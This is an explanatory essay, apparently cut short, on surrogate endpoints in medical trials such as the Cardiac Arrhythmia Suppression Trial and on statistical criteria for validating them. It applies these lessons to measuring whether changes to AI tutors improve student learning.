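# Surrogate endpoints in tutoring trials and what they imply for AI evaluation

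## What a surrogate endpoint is, and the measures a tutoring trial can use

A surrogate endpoint is a measure that researchers use in a trial in place of the result they care about, usually because that result takes too long or costs too much to observe. The term comes from medicine, but the same problem arises wherever people must decide before they know the outcome. Suppose a team changes how its AI tutor responds when a student gets stuck. Within a week, students with the new version write more to the tutor and stay longer, but the exam that matters to their schools is months away, and the team has other changes waiting. Most companies in this position decide before the long-term results are in. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with people from 15 online platforms, reports that typical experiments last between three days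 and three months, after which the companies extrapolate.

A trial's target outcome is the result that researchers ultimately want to know about. In medicine this may be survival; in tutoring it is what a student can do later without help. A proxy is any measure used in place of the target outcome because it is faster or cheaper to obtain. A surrogate endpoint, or surrogate, is a proxy from which researchers infer a treatment's effect on the target outcome. Medical usage is looser, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) lists "proxy" among the synonyms of "surrogate". The distinction is still useful because a proxy can be used sensibly without inferring anything about a treatment, as when a teacher checks practice minutes to see which students have stopped practicing.

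An intermediate measure is anything researchers observe between the treatment and the target outcome. It needs supporting evidence to count as a surrogate. The glossary in the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016) grades surrogates by how much evidence there is, from candidates still under evaluation to validated surrogates, which can support a drug's approval without further studies of the benefit itself.

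Surrogates are common in medicine. Manyara and colleagues cite estimates that between 20% and 78% of trials use one as the primary outcome, depending on the disease area and the definition. Surrogates make trials shorter, smaller and cheaper, but researchers learn less about the true benefit and can miss harms, which are less likely to appear in a small trial with a short follow-up. In tutoring, a late harm would be a student relying on the tutor all autumn and then being unable to start a problem alone in spring.

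### How a randomized trial measures an effect

In a randomized trial, researchers randomly assign students to the new tutor or to a comparison group. Students differ in prior knowledge, motivation and much else, but random assignment evens out those differences on average. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the tutor is the likely cause.

Researchers usually express effects on test scores in standard deviations (SDs), a measure of how spread out the scores are. This lets them compare results from different tests. A gain of 0.10 SD would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

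The intention-to-treat effect is the difference in average outcomes between the randomly assigned groups, whether or not students used the tutor. Dropping the non-users would undo the randomization, because students who choose to use a tutor differ from those who ignore it. But including them dilutes the measured effect. According to Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open*, only around 15% of students with access to Khanmigo, the online practice platform's AI tutor, engage with it. If a tutor raised its users' scores by 0.20 SD and had no effect on other students, the intention-to-treat effect at 15% use would be 0.03 SD.

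Small effects need very large trials. By a common rule of thumb, each group needs about 16/*d*² students, where *d* is the effect in SDs, for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. That comes to 400 students per group for an effect of 0.20 SD, 6,400 for 0.05 and nearly 18,000 for 0.03. (Adjusting for earlier test scores lowers these numbers, and randomizing whole schools raises them.)

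A confidence interval shows how much an estimate could be off. If researchers repeated a trial many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. With 500 students in each group, the interval for a simple comparison of test scores extends about 0.12 SD on either side of the estimate. If a trial of that size finds an effect of 0.02 SD, the interval runs from −0.10 to 0.14 SD. That range includes a gain well worth having, so the result is weak evidence that the tutor does not work.

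### The sequence of measures in tutoring

A tutoring trial has many places to look between switching the tutor on and the exam.

| Measure | Example | Earliest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The school turns the tutor on for a student | First day |
| Minutes used | The student spends 40 minutes a week on the platform | Days |
| Cognitive engagement | The student explains a step instead of typing "idk" | During the conversation |
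| Success with help | The student corrects a mistake right after a hint | Seconds or minutes |
| Next-item correctness | The student solves the next problem on the same skill alone | Minutes |
| Mastery threshold | The student gets three answers right in a row | One sitting to several days |
| Delayed test | The student solves a problem on that skill a week later, without help | Days or weeks |
| Standardized test | The student sits the state mathematics exam | Months |

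The rows are ordered from the treatment toward the target outcome, which only roughly matches the order of waiting time. The advantages and drawbacks of each step are easiest to see if we start from the exam and work back.

A standardized test is broad, students take it unaided, and the company that makes the tutor does not write it, but it is poorly suited to judging one change to a tutor. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming point out in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* that outcomes that matter to patients often reflect many factors, which shrinks the effect that any one treatment can be expected to have. An exam score likewise reflects a year of teaching, and the wording of a hint is a tiny part of that. Prihar, Vanacore and colleagues describe in *Effective Evaluation of Online Learning Interventions with Surrogate Measures* how ASSISTments, a platform for school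 mathematics, can randomize students afresh at every problem. By the end of an assignment, a student may have met many experimental versions of the help, so a final test score also cannot show which of them affected it.

A delayed test saves months of waiting and still requires the student to work alone after having time to forget, but it covers less material. A *description of a skill builder* (the ASSISTments platform's name for a practice set on one skill) describes an optional test of this kind. A week after finishing a set, the student gets one problem from it and has to redo the set if the answer is wrong. One problem is an imprecise measure of a single student, but the average over thousands of students can be precise.

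Mastery thresholds can be measured without a wait. In a skill builder, the threshold is three correct answers in a row, which ASSISTments' *What are Skill Builders* says "is considered mastery". Some students reach the threshold by luck. A student who has an even chance on every problem and never improves has about a 51% chance of getting three in a row right somewhere in the first ten problems. Students who reach the threshold can also differ greatly. In the sample class report that accompanies the skill-builder description, one student gets the first three problems right in 34 seconds and another needs 13 attempts over two days.

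Next-item correctness is quicker still, and it can be measured many times for each student. In *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education*, Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues (2026) define it at Khan Academy as how often a student who has used Khanmigo gets the next item right in the same exercise and session. Only items that the student attempts without Khanmigo count. They say that their metrics respond within one or two weeks of an experiment. The measure captures near transfer, which is applying what one has just learned to a new problem on the same skill. Far transfer is success on tasks that look different, such as a mixed set in which the student must first work out which method applies. A student may get the next item right by copying a procedure explained minutes earlier, and the metric would count that as success.

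Because the measure counts only unaided attempts, the percentage can also rise without anyone learning more. If a change leads weaker students to ask for help again on the next item, those students drop out of the count. Randomization doesn't prevent this, because they leave the count after assignment.

Success with help can be measured without a next item. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), for example, uses as one of its outcomes whether students correct a mistake directly after a hint or a tutoring exchange. This measure is useful for finding explanations that confuse students. But it doesn't require students to work alone, so a tutor that simply gave away every answer could score close to 100%.

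Some measures further from the final learning outcome don't depend on right answers. One is cognitive engagement, which is how far a student reasons during the exchange rather than waiting or fishing for the answer. *Cognitive Engagement in GenAI Tutor Conversations* (Weatherholtz, Hill and colleagues, 2025) sorts conversations into passive ones (the student types "yes" or "help", or guesses), active ones (the student follows the tutor's steps mechanically) and constructive ones (the student asks a pointed question, explains their thinking or draws an inference). A language model does the sorting, after checks against human experts, so the measure works at scale, even when students bring in outside homework and the platform has no next item to set. It measures behavior that theory links to learning, and Khan Academy's own reasoning relies on that link. Constructive conversations are also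 rare, making up less than 1% of the Khanmigo conversations from six US school districts.

Minutes used and messages sent come straight from the logs, so there is no judge to calibrate. But a team that looks only at these measures cannot tell whether a student is absorbed or lost. Access is the simplest measure and the least informative. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that 96% of the students in the study tried Khanmigo at least once, yet the median student messaged it on only a third of the days they practiced.

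Even the final exam is a surrogate for something else. *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (2025) notes that researchers often use posttest performance "as a proxy for learning", and learning itself matters partly for what it leads to. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a policy maker choosing class sizes. The goal may be students' later success in the labor market, but only test scores are available in time, so they serve as surrogates. They may be incomplete, since smaller classes could also raise earnings through habits and social skills that the tests don't measure. How well test scores work as a proxy also depends on the outcome. *Putting School Surveys to the Test* (Angrist, Hull and colleagues, 2025) found that measures based on test scores predict a school's effect on college attainment better than surveys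 do, but surveys better predict its effect on high school graduation.

Whether a measure is a surrogate therefore depends on how it is used. A mathematics exam is the target outcome for a school that wants its students to pass, but a surrogate for an economist who studies earnings. In the standard problem that Sigerson and colleagues set out, the target is the number of daily users on a platform after six months, and the proxy is a week of clicks and return visits. For someone who wants to know what students have learned, that target would itself be an early and rather distant proxy.

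### Predicting who learns and predicting what a change does

A product team needs evidence that raising the proxy makes students learn more. Very often, its evidence shows only that students who score high on the proxy learn more. The two claims sound alike, and people easily confuse them.

Suppose half the students in a school are keen on mathematics, practice 60 minutes a week and gain 10 points over the year, while the other half practice 10 minutes a week and gain 4 points. The platform then adds a reward for daily streaks, and everyone practices 20 minutes more a week. If the team assumes that practice caused the whole difference between the two halves, 6 points for 50 minutes, it will forecast a gain of 2.4 points. But the keen students may have learned more because they listened in class and did their homework. In that case the extra minutes could add nothing, even though practice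 and gains were correlated in last year's data.

In medicine, as *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) explains, low-risk patients tend to do well on both the surrogate and survival, so the two are correlated across patients even if a drug's effect on one is unrelated to its effect on the other. The paper calls it "a conceptual mistake" to assume that a treatment that shifts the surrogate will shift survival to match. Sigerson and colleagues give an example from online platforms, where people with more free time are more active this week and also more likely to still be using the platform in the long run.

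In an interview with Weiss (2026), in *Kristen’s Corner Winter 2026*, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, Kristen DiCerbo, says that students who bring an average of two new skills a week to "proficient" make significant yearly gains on test scores. She says her team monitors the share of students who reach two skills while piloting a new version of the student experience, and tries to increase it. The test-score gains are evidence about which students learn, but whether increasing that share would help more students learn depends on how it is done. More practice might well help, whereas easier questions would raise the share but teach very little.

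Careful statistics can reduce this problem but not eliminate it. Weatherholtz and colleagues compared students with themselves and found that a student was about 10 percentage points more likely to get the next item right after a sustained constructive conversation than after a passive one. This comparison rules out stable differences in ability or motivation, but students may still reason aloud on days when they are already alert. The researchers acknowledge that they observed engagement and did not randomize it. In about two-thirds of cases, the student also used the tutor on the next item. The analysis adjusts for this, but some of the apparent learning may still be continued help from the tutor.

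Raising a measure can also improve learning even if the students who rank highest on it aren't the ones who learn most. Struggling students tend to ask for more hints, so hint use may be correlated with low scores even if every hint helps. And when a proxy does lead to learning, a change to the tutor can still affect learning in other ways. For example, longer explanations might keep students on the platform longer but leave them less to work out for themselves.

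To support the claim about raising the proxy, researchers have to test enough different changes in randomized trials, measuring both the proxy and the target outcome, to see whether the effects on the two are correlated. Agencies that assess whether health systems should pay for a treatment rank the evidence accordingly. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement* (2025) puts biological plausibility at the lowest level, an association across individual patients above it, and an association between treatment effects in randomized trials at the top.

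## The heart-rhythm drugs that improved the surrogate and raised deaths

In the 1980s, doctors who treated extra heartbeats after a heart attack had the two weaker kinds of evidence, a plausible mechanism and a higher death rate among patients with many extra beats. They lacked a randomized trial showing that drugs that suppressed the beats also saved lives. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency, ran the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to test whether they did. Less than two years after enrollment began, the investigators stopped testing two of the three drugs because patients taking them were dying at more than twice the rate of patients on placebo.

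### Why the extra beats seemed a good surrogate

Ventricular premature beats are heartbeats that start too early, in one of the heart's lower chambers. Healthy people have them, usually without noticing, but they are more worrying after a heart attack. According to NHLBI's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* (1999), the trial's registry entry, 8 to 15% of people who recover from a heart attack die in the following year. About half of those deaths are sudden, presumably because the heart falls into a fatal rhythm. If premature beats could set off such a rhythm, a drug that removed them should prevent sudden deaths.

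The statistics seemed to support this. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) notes that frequent extra beats predicted death even after researchers accounted for how well the heart pumped, so the beats seemed to be more than a sign of a weak heart. They were also easy to measure with a portable recorder worn for a day, whereas a trial that counted deaths would need thousands of patients.

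The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already approved two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, for patients whose rhythm problems caused symptoms or threatened their lives. Doctors also often prescribed them to people with harmless-looking extra beats. Maloney cites manufacturers' estimates that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two when the CAST results came out.

There were some reasons for doubt. Beta blockers, an older class of heart drug, prolonged life after a heart attack, but apparently not by suppressing extra beats. No trial of any other rhythm drug had shown a significant benefit. NHLBI considered those trials inconclusive because most were small and had not selected patients with frequent extra beats. It first ran a pilot study with 500 patients, which was too small to reveal any effect on deaths but showed that a larger trial was feasible.

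### Choosing patients who responded to the drugs

To enter CAST, patients needed at least six extra heartbeats an hour and no more than mild symptoms. Everyone then took a real drug for a trial period while doctors adjusted the treatment. Patients could continue only if they tolerated the drug and it reduced their extra beats by at least 80% and their short bursts of rapid beats by at least 90%, according to NHLBI's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a summary that accompanies the trial data.

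By the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this phase, and 1,727 of them had met the requirements and been randomly assigned an active drug or a matching placebo. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew which. The trial compared encainide or flecainide with placebo in 1,455 of these patients, and the third drug, moricizine, with placebo in the other 272.

This design gave the surrogate a very favorable test, because everyone on an active drug in CAST had already shown strong suppression. An ordinary trial that finds no benefit leaves open the possibility that the drug didn't suppress enough beats in enough patients. A tutoring trial would be similar to CAST if it enrolled only students whose engagement had clearly risen with the tutor. Patients who reacted badly dropped out before randomization, so the comparison probably made the drugs look safer than they were.

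### The deaths

The independent board that monitored the data had a rule for stopping early if the drugs proved beneficial and, as DeMets explains in the lecture slides *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes*, an advisory rule for harm. In April 1989, the board was surprised to find harm. The CAST Investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989) found that after an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, against 22 of 725 on placebo. The relative risk was 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from arrhythmia and nonfatal cardiac arrests, but there were 33 of these events among patients on the drugs and 9 among those on placebo.

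The final analysis included a few more patients and deaths. Journal Watch (1991) reports 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (American College of Cardiology, 2010) reports one-year survival of 90% on active drugs and 95% on placebo. A doctor would have had great difficulty noticing the extra deaths, because losing one patient in ten over a year is within the normal range after a heart attack, and the patients' recordings would have looked excellent.

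Fainting, angina, heart failure and repeat heart attacks were about equally common in the two groups, so a safety check based on any of these would also have passed the drugs. Patients on the drugs survived such events less often, and in 1991 the investigators could not explain why. Later analyses point to a dangerous interaction between the drugs and a fresh shortage of blood to the heart muscle. For example, *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy* cites a relative risk of death of 8.7 among patients who had had a non-Q-wave heart attack and 1.7 among those who had had a Q-wave heart attack.

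Comparing patients by how well they responded to the drugs would have been misleading, even with careful adjustment. Across CAST and its successor, patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had a 41% lower risk of arrhythmic death or cardiac arrest than those whose beats were hard to suppress. Adjusting for age, heart function and other differences only reduced this to 34%. Without a placebo group, researchers could easily have taken this as evidence that suppression saves lives. A better explanation is that people who respond easily are healthier in ways the adjustment missed.

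The investigators continued with moricizine in a second trial, CAST-II. They changed the entry rules to enroll patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias, who presumably had more to gain (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992). They stopped that trial early too, in August 1991, because of excess deaths on the drug.

CAST provided decisive evidence about the patients it enrolled, but weaker evidence about others. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, accepts that the results justified a prominent warning on flecainide's label for patients who have had a heart attack and whose hearts pump weakly. It argues that doctors then wrongly extended the finding to many heart conditions that CAST had not studied.

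### Four ways a surrogate can fail

In 1996 the biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets described four ways a surrogate can mislead. In their ideal case, the treatment's whole effect on the outcome passes through the surrogate, a condition the statistician Ross Prentice had formalized in 1989. Each of the four failures violates that condition in a different way.

A surrogate may predict the outcome without affecting it. Fleming gave an example in a talk summarized in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011). Pregnant women with HIV who have more CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, are much less likely to pass the virus to their babies, but raising the count with a drug late in pregnancy does not reduce transmission. Similarly, practice minutes might predict learning only because keen students log more of them.

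A surrogate may also be on only one of several paths to the outcome. If the treatment doesn't affect the others, the surrogate overstates the benefit. In CAST's placebo group, arrhythmia caused 16 of the 26 deaths, so even a harmless drug that prevented every fatal arrhythmia would not have prevented the other ten deaths. Likewise, a tutor may improve how well students carry out a procedure, but the exam also tests whether they can tell which procedure to use.

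A treatment can also work without acting through the surrogate, so it can look useless even when it is effective. Fleming's example is gamma-interferon, which researchers tested in children with chronic granulomatous disease, an immune disorder that leads to serious infections. The researchers had considered judging the drug by how well the children's immune systems killed bacteria, but they worried that this could mislead them and ran a year-long trial with a clinical outcome instead. The drug reduced the rate of that outcome by 70% and had no measurable effect on bacterial killing. Beta blockers seem to have worked in much the same way, without acting through extra beats. In tutoring, a clearer explanation might help students learn more while reducing the minutes they spend on a platform.

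Finally, the treatment may do harm by a route that the surrogate doesn't capture. Fleming puts CAST in this category, and the death counts support him. There were 63 deaths among patients on the drugs, where the placebo rate implies about 26, so the drugs must have killed people. Harmless drugs would have left the death rate unchanged if extra beats were just a sign of a damaged heart, or lowered it by less than doctors hoped if the beats caused only some of the deaths.

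It is harder to tell whether the extra beats themselves contributed to deaths. If suppressing them saved some lives, the drugs' other effects killed more people than the totals suggest, because the trial shows only the net result. Placebo patients with more extra beats did not die more often, which suggests that the beats were a poor target. But this evidence is weak, since only 26 placebo patients died and everyone in the trial had at least six extra beats an hour.

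Fleming described a similar harm in a trial of patients with end-stage kidney disease, who often have too few red blood cells. Within each arm of the trial, patients whose red-cell level (hematocrit) was 10 points higher had a 30% lower risk of death. A high dose of the drug Epogen raised hematocrit by nearly 10 points compared with the standard dose, so one would have expected at least 25% fewer deaths. Instead, the death rate was 30% higher, probably in part because the drug caused blood clots.

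A treatment can also change what a measurement means. DeMets describes a trial of sodium fluoride in 202 women with weakened bones. Fluoride raised bone density in the spine by 35%, but the fluoride group had 72 fractures outside the spine and the comparison group had 24. Denser bone is usually stronger, but the bone that grew under fluoride evidently was not. Similarly, if a tutoring system asks easier questions, reaching its mastery threshold could stop being a sign that a student has mastered the material.

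### Surrogates that have held up

Blood pressure is one of the few surrogates that Fleming counts as validated. Many randomized trials of blood-pressure drugs measured both blood pressure and clinical outcomes, and the size of a drug's effect on blood pressure predicted its effect on outcomes. Extra heartbeats had no such record before CAST. The blood-pressure trials also covered several classes of drug. If drugs that work in different ways all lower blood pressure and all improve outcomes by about the expected amount, the benefit is less likely to come from a side effect of one of them.

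Even this surrogate has limits. Fleming describes it as valid for the types of drug and the outcomes in those trials, and he warns that very large reductions in blood pressure do not always bring further benefit. He also qualifies the use of HIV viral load, the amount of virus in the blood. If a treatment keeps the virus undetectable for a year in patients with very low CD4 counts, he thinks that result is probably a fairly reliable guide to the treatment's effect on AIDS-related illness and death. He considers the question much more complicated for newly infected people, who may stay well for years and for whom a quick measure would be more useful.

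Colon cancer involves a similar trade-off. A meta-analysis of 18 randomized trials of chemotherapy after surgery found that treatments improved survival in proportion to how much they delayed or reduced recurrence. But recurrence happens late in the disease, close to death, so measuring it instead of survival shortens the wait only modestly. As Fleming puts it, "surrogates tend to work best where you need them the least." In tutoring, the equivalent of recurrence is a delayed test.

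A surrogate's good record with earlier treatments can fail to carry over to a new one, as happened with cholesterol. In 50 trials of early treatments, LDL cholesterol fell by about 10% and overall survival did not change. Statins lowered it by about 30%, and survival improved. Torcetrapib, which researchers later combined with a statin, lowered LDL cholesterol and raised the supposedly protective HDL cholesterol, but increased deaths. Similarly, a tutoring company might find across many experiments that better hints raise both next-item correctness and delayed test scores. That would be good evidence that next-item correctness will predict delayed scores for the next change to the hints, but much weaker evidence that it will do so for a new reward system.

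### How drug regulators use surrogates

The FDA can grant accelerated approval based on a surrogate that has not been validated, as blood pressure has, if it judges the surrogate "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". Patients with serious diseases can then get a drug sooner, and the company generally has to confirm the benefit in further trials. Fleming argues that even these surrogates need more than a correlation with clinical outcomes. The surrogate should capture the main way the disease does harm, and the treatment's effect on it should be strong and lasting enough to matter to patients.

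Accelerated approval is faster but more likely to be wrong, so it depends on the later trials. An online platform could take the same approach by releasing a change based on a proxy while keeping a random group of students on the old version until the exam.

Full approval based on a surrogate carries risks too. The FDA considered two diabetes drugs, muraglitazar and rosiglitazone, for full approval based on their effect on hemoglobin A1c, a standard measure of blood sugar control. Researchers later linked both drugs to higher risks of death, stroke and heart attack.

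Relying on a surrogate also makes it harder to decide what to do when a harm is discovered. Natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug, received accelerated approval because it reduced relapses within a year. Doctors then found that it increased the risk of a rare and serious brain infection. To decide whether to keep using it, they needed to know how much it helped patients, and a year of relapse data gave only limited evidence of that. Fleming thinks evidence of slower progression to needing a cane or a wheelchair would have given them a much stronger reason to continue.

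## The statistical conditions for trusting a surrogate

Since 1989, statisticians have proposed several formal conditions that a surrogate should meet. Their differences are easier to see in a hypothetical trial, in which a school system randomly assigns each student to its current tutor or a new one, and all students later take a test without help.

| | Current tutor | New tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Students who reach mastery | 40% | 70% |
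| Pass rate among students who reach mastery | 60% | 45% |
| Pass rate among the rest | 30% | 25% |
| Overall pass rate | 42% | 39% |

In both groups, students who reach mastery pass more often than the rest, by 30 percentage points with the current tutor and 20 with the new one. The new tutor also brings more students to mastery (70% compared with 40%), so a team that looked only at mastery would release it. But only 39% of its students pass (0.70 × 45% + 0.30 × 25%), compared with 42% for the current tutor (0.40 × 60% + 0.60 × 30%). This is a surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and the surrogate is associated with better outcomes, but the treatment still worsens the outcome.

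In the formulas below, Z is the treatment (which tutor a student gets), S is the surrogate (reaching mastery) and Y is the target outcome (passing the later test).

### Prentice's condition

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, defined a surrogate by what researchers can do with it. A test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the target outcome. His main condition for this is

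P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)

For mastery to be a trustworthy surrogate for passing, knowing which tutor a student used must not help us predict whether the student passes once we know whether they reached mastery. Mastery must also predict passing, since otherwise a change in mastery would not be evidence of a change in passing.

If the condition held in the invented trial, the current tutor's pass rates of 60% and 30% would also apply to the new tutor's students. The forecast would be 0.70 × 60% + 0.30 × 30% = 51%, which is 12 points too high. The new tutor may ask easier questions, so that students reach the threshold knowing less. The pass rate among the other students could have dropped from 30% to 25% because the strongest of them moved up into the mastery group. The remaining students would then pass less often even if the tutor did them no harm.

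The condition is very hard to meet. Prentice discusses a plan to judge breast cancer screening by the number of advanced cancers instead of deaths. The definition of "advanced" would have to be broad enough that women without such a diagnosis had almost no risk of dying of breast cancer, yet narrow enough that screened and unscreened women faced the same risk after the diagnosis. Broadening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet. A mastery threshold has a similar problem because it groups students who barely reach it with students who could have passed the test weeks ago. A tutor that changes the mix of students within a category violates the condition.

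A surrogate meets the condition only for the treatments being compared. Prentice suggested that blood pressure may work as a surrogate for comparing blood-pressure drugs, but probably not cholesterol drugs. Smoking may work for comparing educational programs against lung cancer, but not drugs meant to prevent it. He was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogates in general and cited the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, in which important differences in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol between the groups did not produce the expected difference in deaths from heart disease.

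For a surrogate with more than two levels, the condition doesn't even guarantee the kind of test Prentice wanted. *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) gives a counterexample, restated here with low, medium and high quiz scores. Students at these levels have a 20%, 50% and 80% chance of passing, whichever tutor they use. The treatment changes the share of students at each level from 10%, 60% and 30% to 30%, 20% and 50%. The surrogate has changed, but 56% of students pass either way. Prentice had assumed that such exact cancellations don't occur.

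Checking the condition is difficult too, because researchers have to show that a difference is absent. Buyse and Molenberghs use a trial of interferon-alpha in 190 patients with macular degeneration, a disease that gradually damages eyesight. They ask whether losing two lines on an eye chart by six months could replace losing three lines by one year as the endpoint. Among patients with the early loss, about 80% in each group had the larger loss at one year. Among the others, 9 of 65 patients on placebo (14%) and 9 of 40 on interferon (23%) had it. Chance could easily produce that difference, but so could a real violation of Prentice's condition.

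### The proportion of the effect explained

Few surrogates will capture a treatment's whole effect, so Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, proposed estimating how much of it they capture. Researchers first estimate the treatment's effect on the outcome, β. They then estimate it again among people with the same value of the surrogate, which gives the adjusted effect β*. The proportion explained is

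1 − β* / β

If adjusting for the surrogate makes the effect disappear, the proportion is 1.

Freedman and colleagues tried this on a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in 3,806 men. The drug reduced heart attacks and deaths from heart disease, and their model estimated the effect at −0.261. Adjusting for cholesterol levels at one year reduced the estimate to −0.131, so lower cholesterol seemed to explain half the benefit. But the 95% confidence interval for that share ran from 7% to 591%, so the researchers could conclude little more than that lower cholesterol explained some of the benefit.

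The method needs a treatment effect that is very large relative to its standard error. Suppose a surrogate explains the entire treatment effect. According to the paper's calculations, if the estimated effect is two standard errors from zero, roughly the usual threshold for significance, researchers have at most a 39% chance of showing that the surrogate explains at least half of it. At four standard errors, the chance is at most 92%. The chance of showing that the surrogate explains at least three-quarters is at most 73%, even at eight standard errors. For a tutor that raises scores by 0.05 SD, a simple comparison would need about 12,800 students per group to reach four standard errors, and few tutoring trials are close to that size.

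The "proportion" can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. In the invented trial, the new tutor's overall effect on passing is −3 points. Among students with the same mastery status, the effect is −10.6 points, averaging the two drops in a simple regression with groups of equal size. The proportion explained is therefore 1 − 10.6/3, or about −250%. The surrogate's apparent benefit and the harm that bypasses it have opposite signs, so neither is a share of the total effect.

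Buyse and Molenberghs suggest reporting two other quantities: the relative effect, which is the treatment's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the surrogate, and the association between surrogate and outcome among people who received the same treatment. In the invented trial, the association is strong in both groups, but the relative effect is −3/30, or −0.1. To predict another treatment's effect on the outcome from its effect on the surrogate, we would have to assume that its relative effect is the same, and we can't test that assumption with the single ratio from one trial.

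### Principal surrogacy

Both approaches so far compare students in the two groups who ended up with the same mastery status, but these students are not alike. With the current tutor 40% of students reach mastery, and with the new one 70% do, so those who reach mastery with the new tutor include many who would not have done so with the current one. Randomization makes the two full groups similar, but not the subgroups that form afterward. *Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* describes a related weakness: a surrogate can satisfy Prentice's condition without affecting the outcome, because the condition doesn't account for factors that affect both.

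In 2002, Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed classifying people by how they would respond to each treatment. Write S(0) for whether a student would reach mastery with the current tutor and S(1) for whether the same student would do so with the new one, and define Y(0) and Y(1) in the same way for passing. A central requirement, which *Informed decision-making* calls causal necessity, is that for each level s of the surrogate

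P(Y(1) | S(0) = S(1) = s) = P(Y(0) | S(0) = S(1) = s)

In words, the treatment can affect passing only among students whose mastery it affects.

The difficulty is that each student uses only one of the tutors. If the new tutor never keeps anyone from reaching mastery, then 40% of students would reach it with either tutor, 30% only with the new one, and 30% with neither. The invented trial's results still fit at least two very different accounts of what happened to these students.

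| Students | Share | Pass rate with current → new tutor, account A | Pass rate with current → new tutor, account B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach mastery either way | 40% | 60% → 60% | 60% → 45% |
| Reach mastery only with the new tutor | 30% | 35% → 25% | 30% → 45% |
| Never reach mastery | 30% | 25% → 25% | 30% → 25% |

Both accounts reproduce every number in the trial, so enrolling more students would not show which is true. In account A, causal necessity holds because the tutor affected only the middle group, the students whose mastery changed. But it harmed them, so a surrogate can meet this requirement and still produce the paradox. In account B, the same students gained 15 points while everyone else lost points. A developer would have reason to keep whatever affected the middle group if B is true, but to remove it if A is true.

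Gilbert and Hudgens extend this idea in *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints*, proposing a measure of how well a treatment's effects on the surrogate predict its effects on the outcome across such groups of people. This is close to what a product team wants to know, but estimating it requires further assumptions or data about how people would have responded to the treatment they didn't get.

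### Trial-level association

If one trial yields only one pair of effects, an obvious remedy is to collect many trials. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, developed the standard version of this approach. Burzykowski, in *Validation of surrogate endpoints*, sets out its two stages. Researchers first estimate, in each trial, the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the target outcome. They then fit a line through the pairs:

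effect on Y = a + b × (effect on S) + error

The trial-level R² is the share of the variation across trials in effects on the outcome that effects on the surrogate account for. If it is close to 1, the surrogate is valid at the trial level, and researchers can use the line to predict the effect on the outcome in a new trial that has measured only the surrogate. The trial-level R² can be close to zero even if the surrogate predicts very well which students pass. The slope b and intercept a also matter. If b is tiny, even a large improvement in the surrogate predicts little improvement in the outcome, and if a is negative, a small improvement in the surrogate may accompany a worse outcome.

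The approach requires measuring both the surrogate and the outcome in every trial, which is expensive when the outcome takes years. Platforms that run many experiments, such as ASSISTments, can more easily supply the data. Noise in the estimated effects can also distort the line.

The larger risk, as with the cholesterol drugs, is that the new treatment differs from the old ones. Suppose the school system has run 40 experiments on the wording of hints, in which the passing rate reliably rose 0.3 points for each 1-point rise in mastery. A line fitted to those experiments predicts that the new tutor, which raises mastery by 30 points, will raise the passing rate by 9 points, but the rate actually falls by 3. The forecast would be just as wrong if the R² across the hint experiments were 0.95. If those experiments never moved mastery by more than 5 points, the forecast also assumes that the relationship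 stays linear far beyond the data.

### Consistent surrogates and how the paradox arises

A more modest aim is to get the direction right. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, defined the surrogate paradox in causal terms: the treatment raises the surrogate, and raising the surrogate improves the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. They showed that surrogates meeting the earlier criteria, including principal surrogacy, can still produce it. They then proposed the "consistent surrogate", for which

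sign of (effect of Z on Y) = sign of (effect of Z on S × effect of S on Y)

This is what a team needs to decide whether a change is an improvement, but it doesn't show how large the improvement is.

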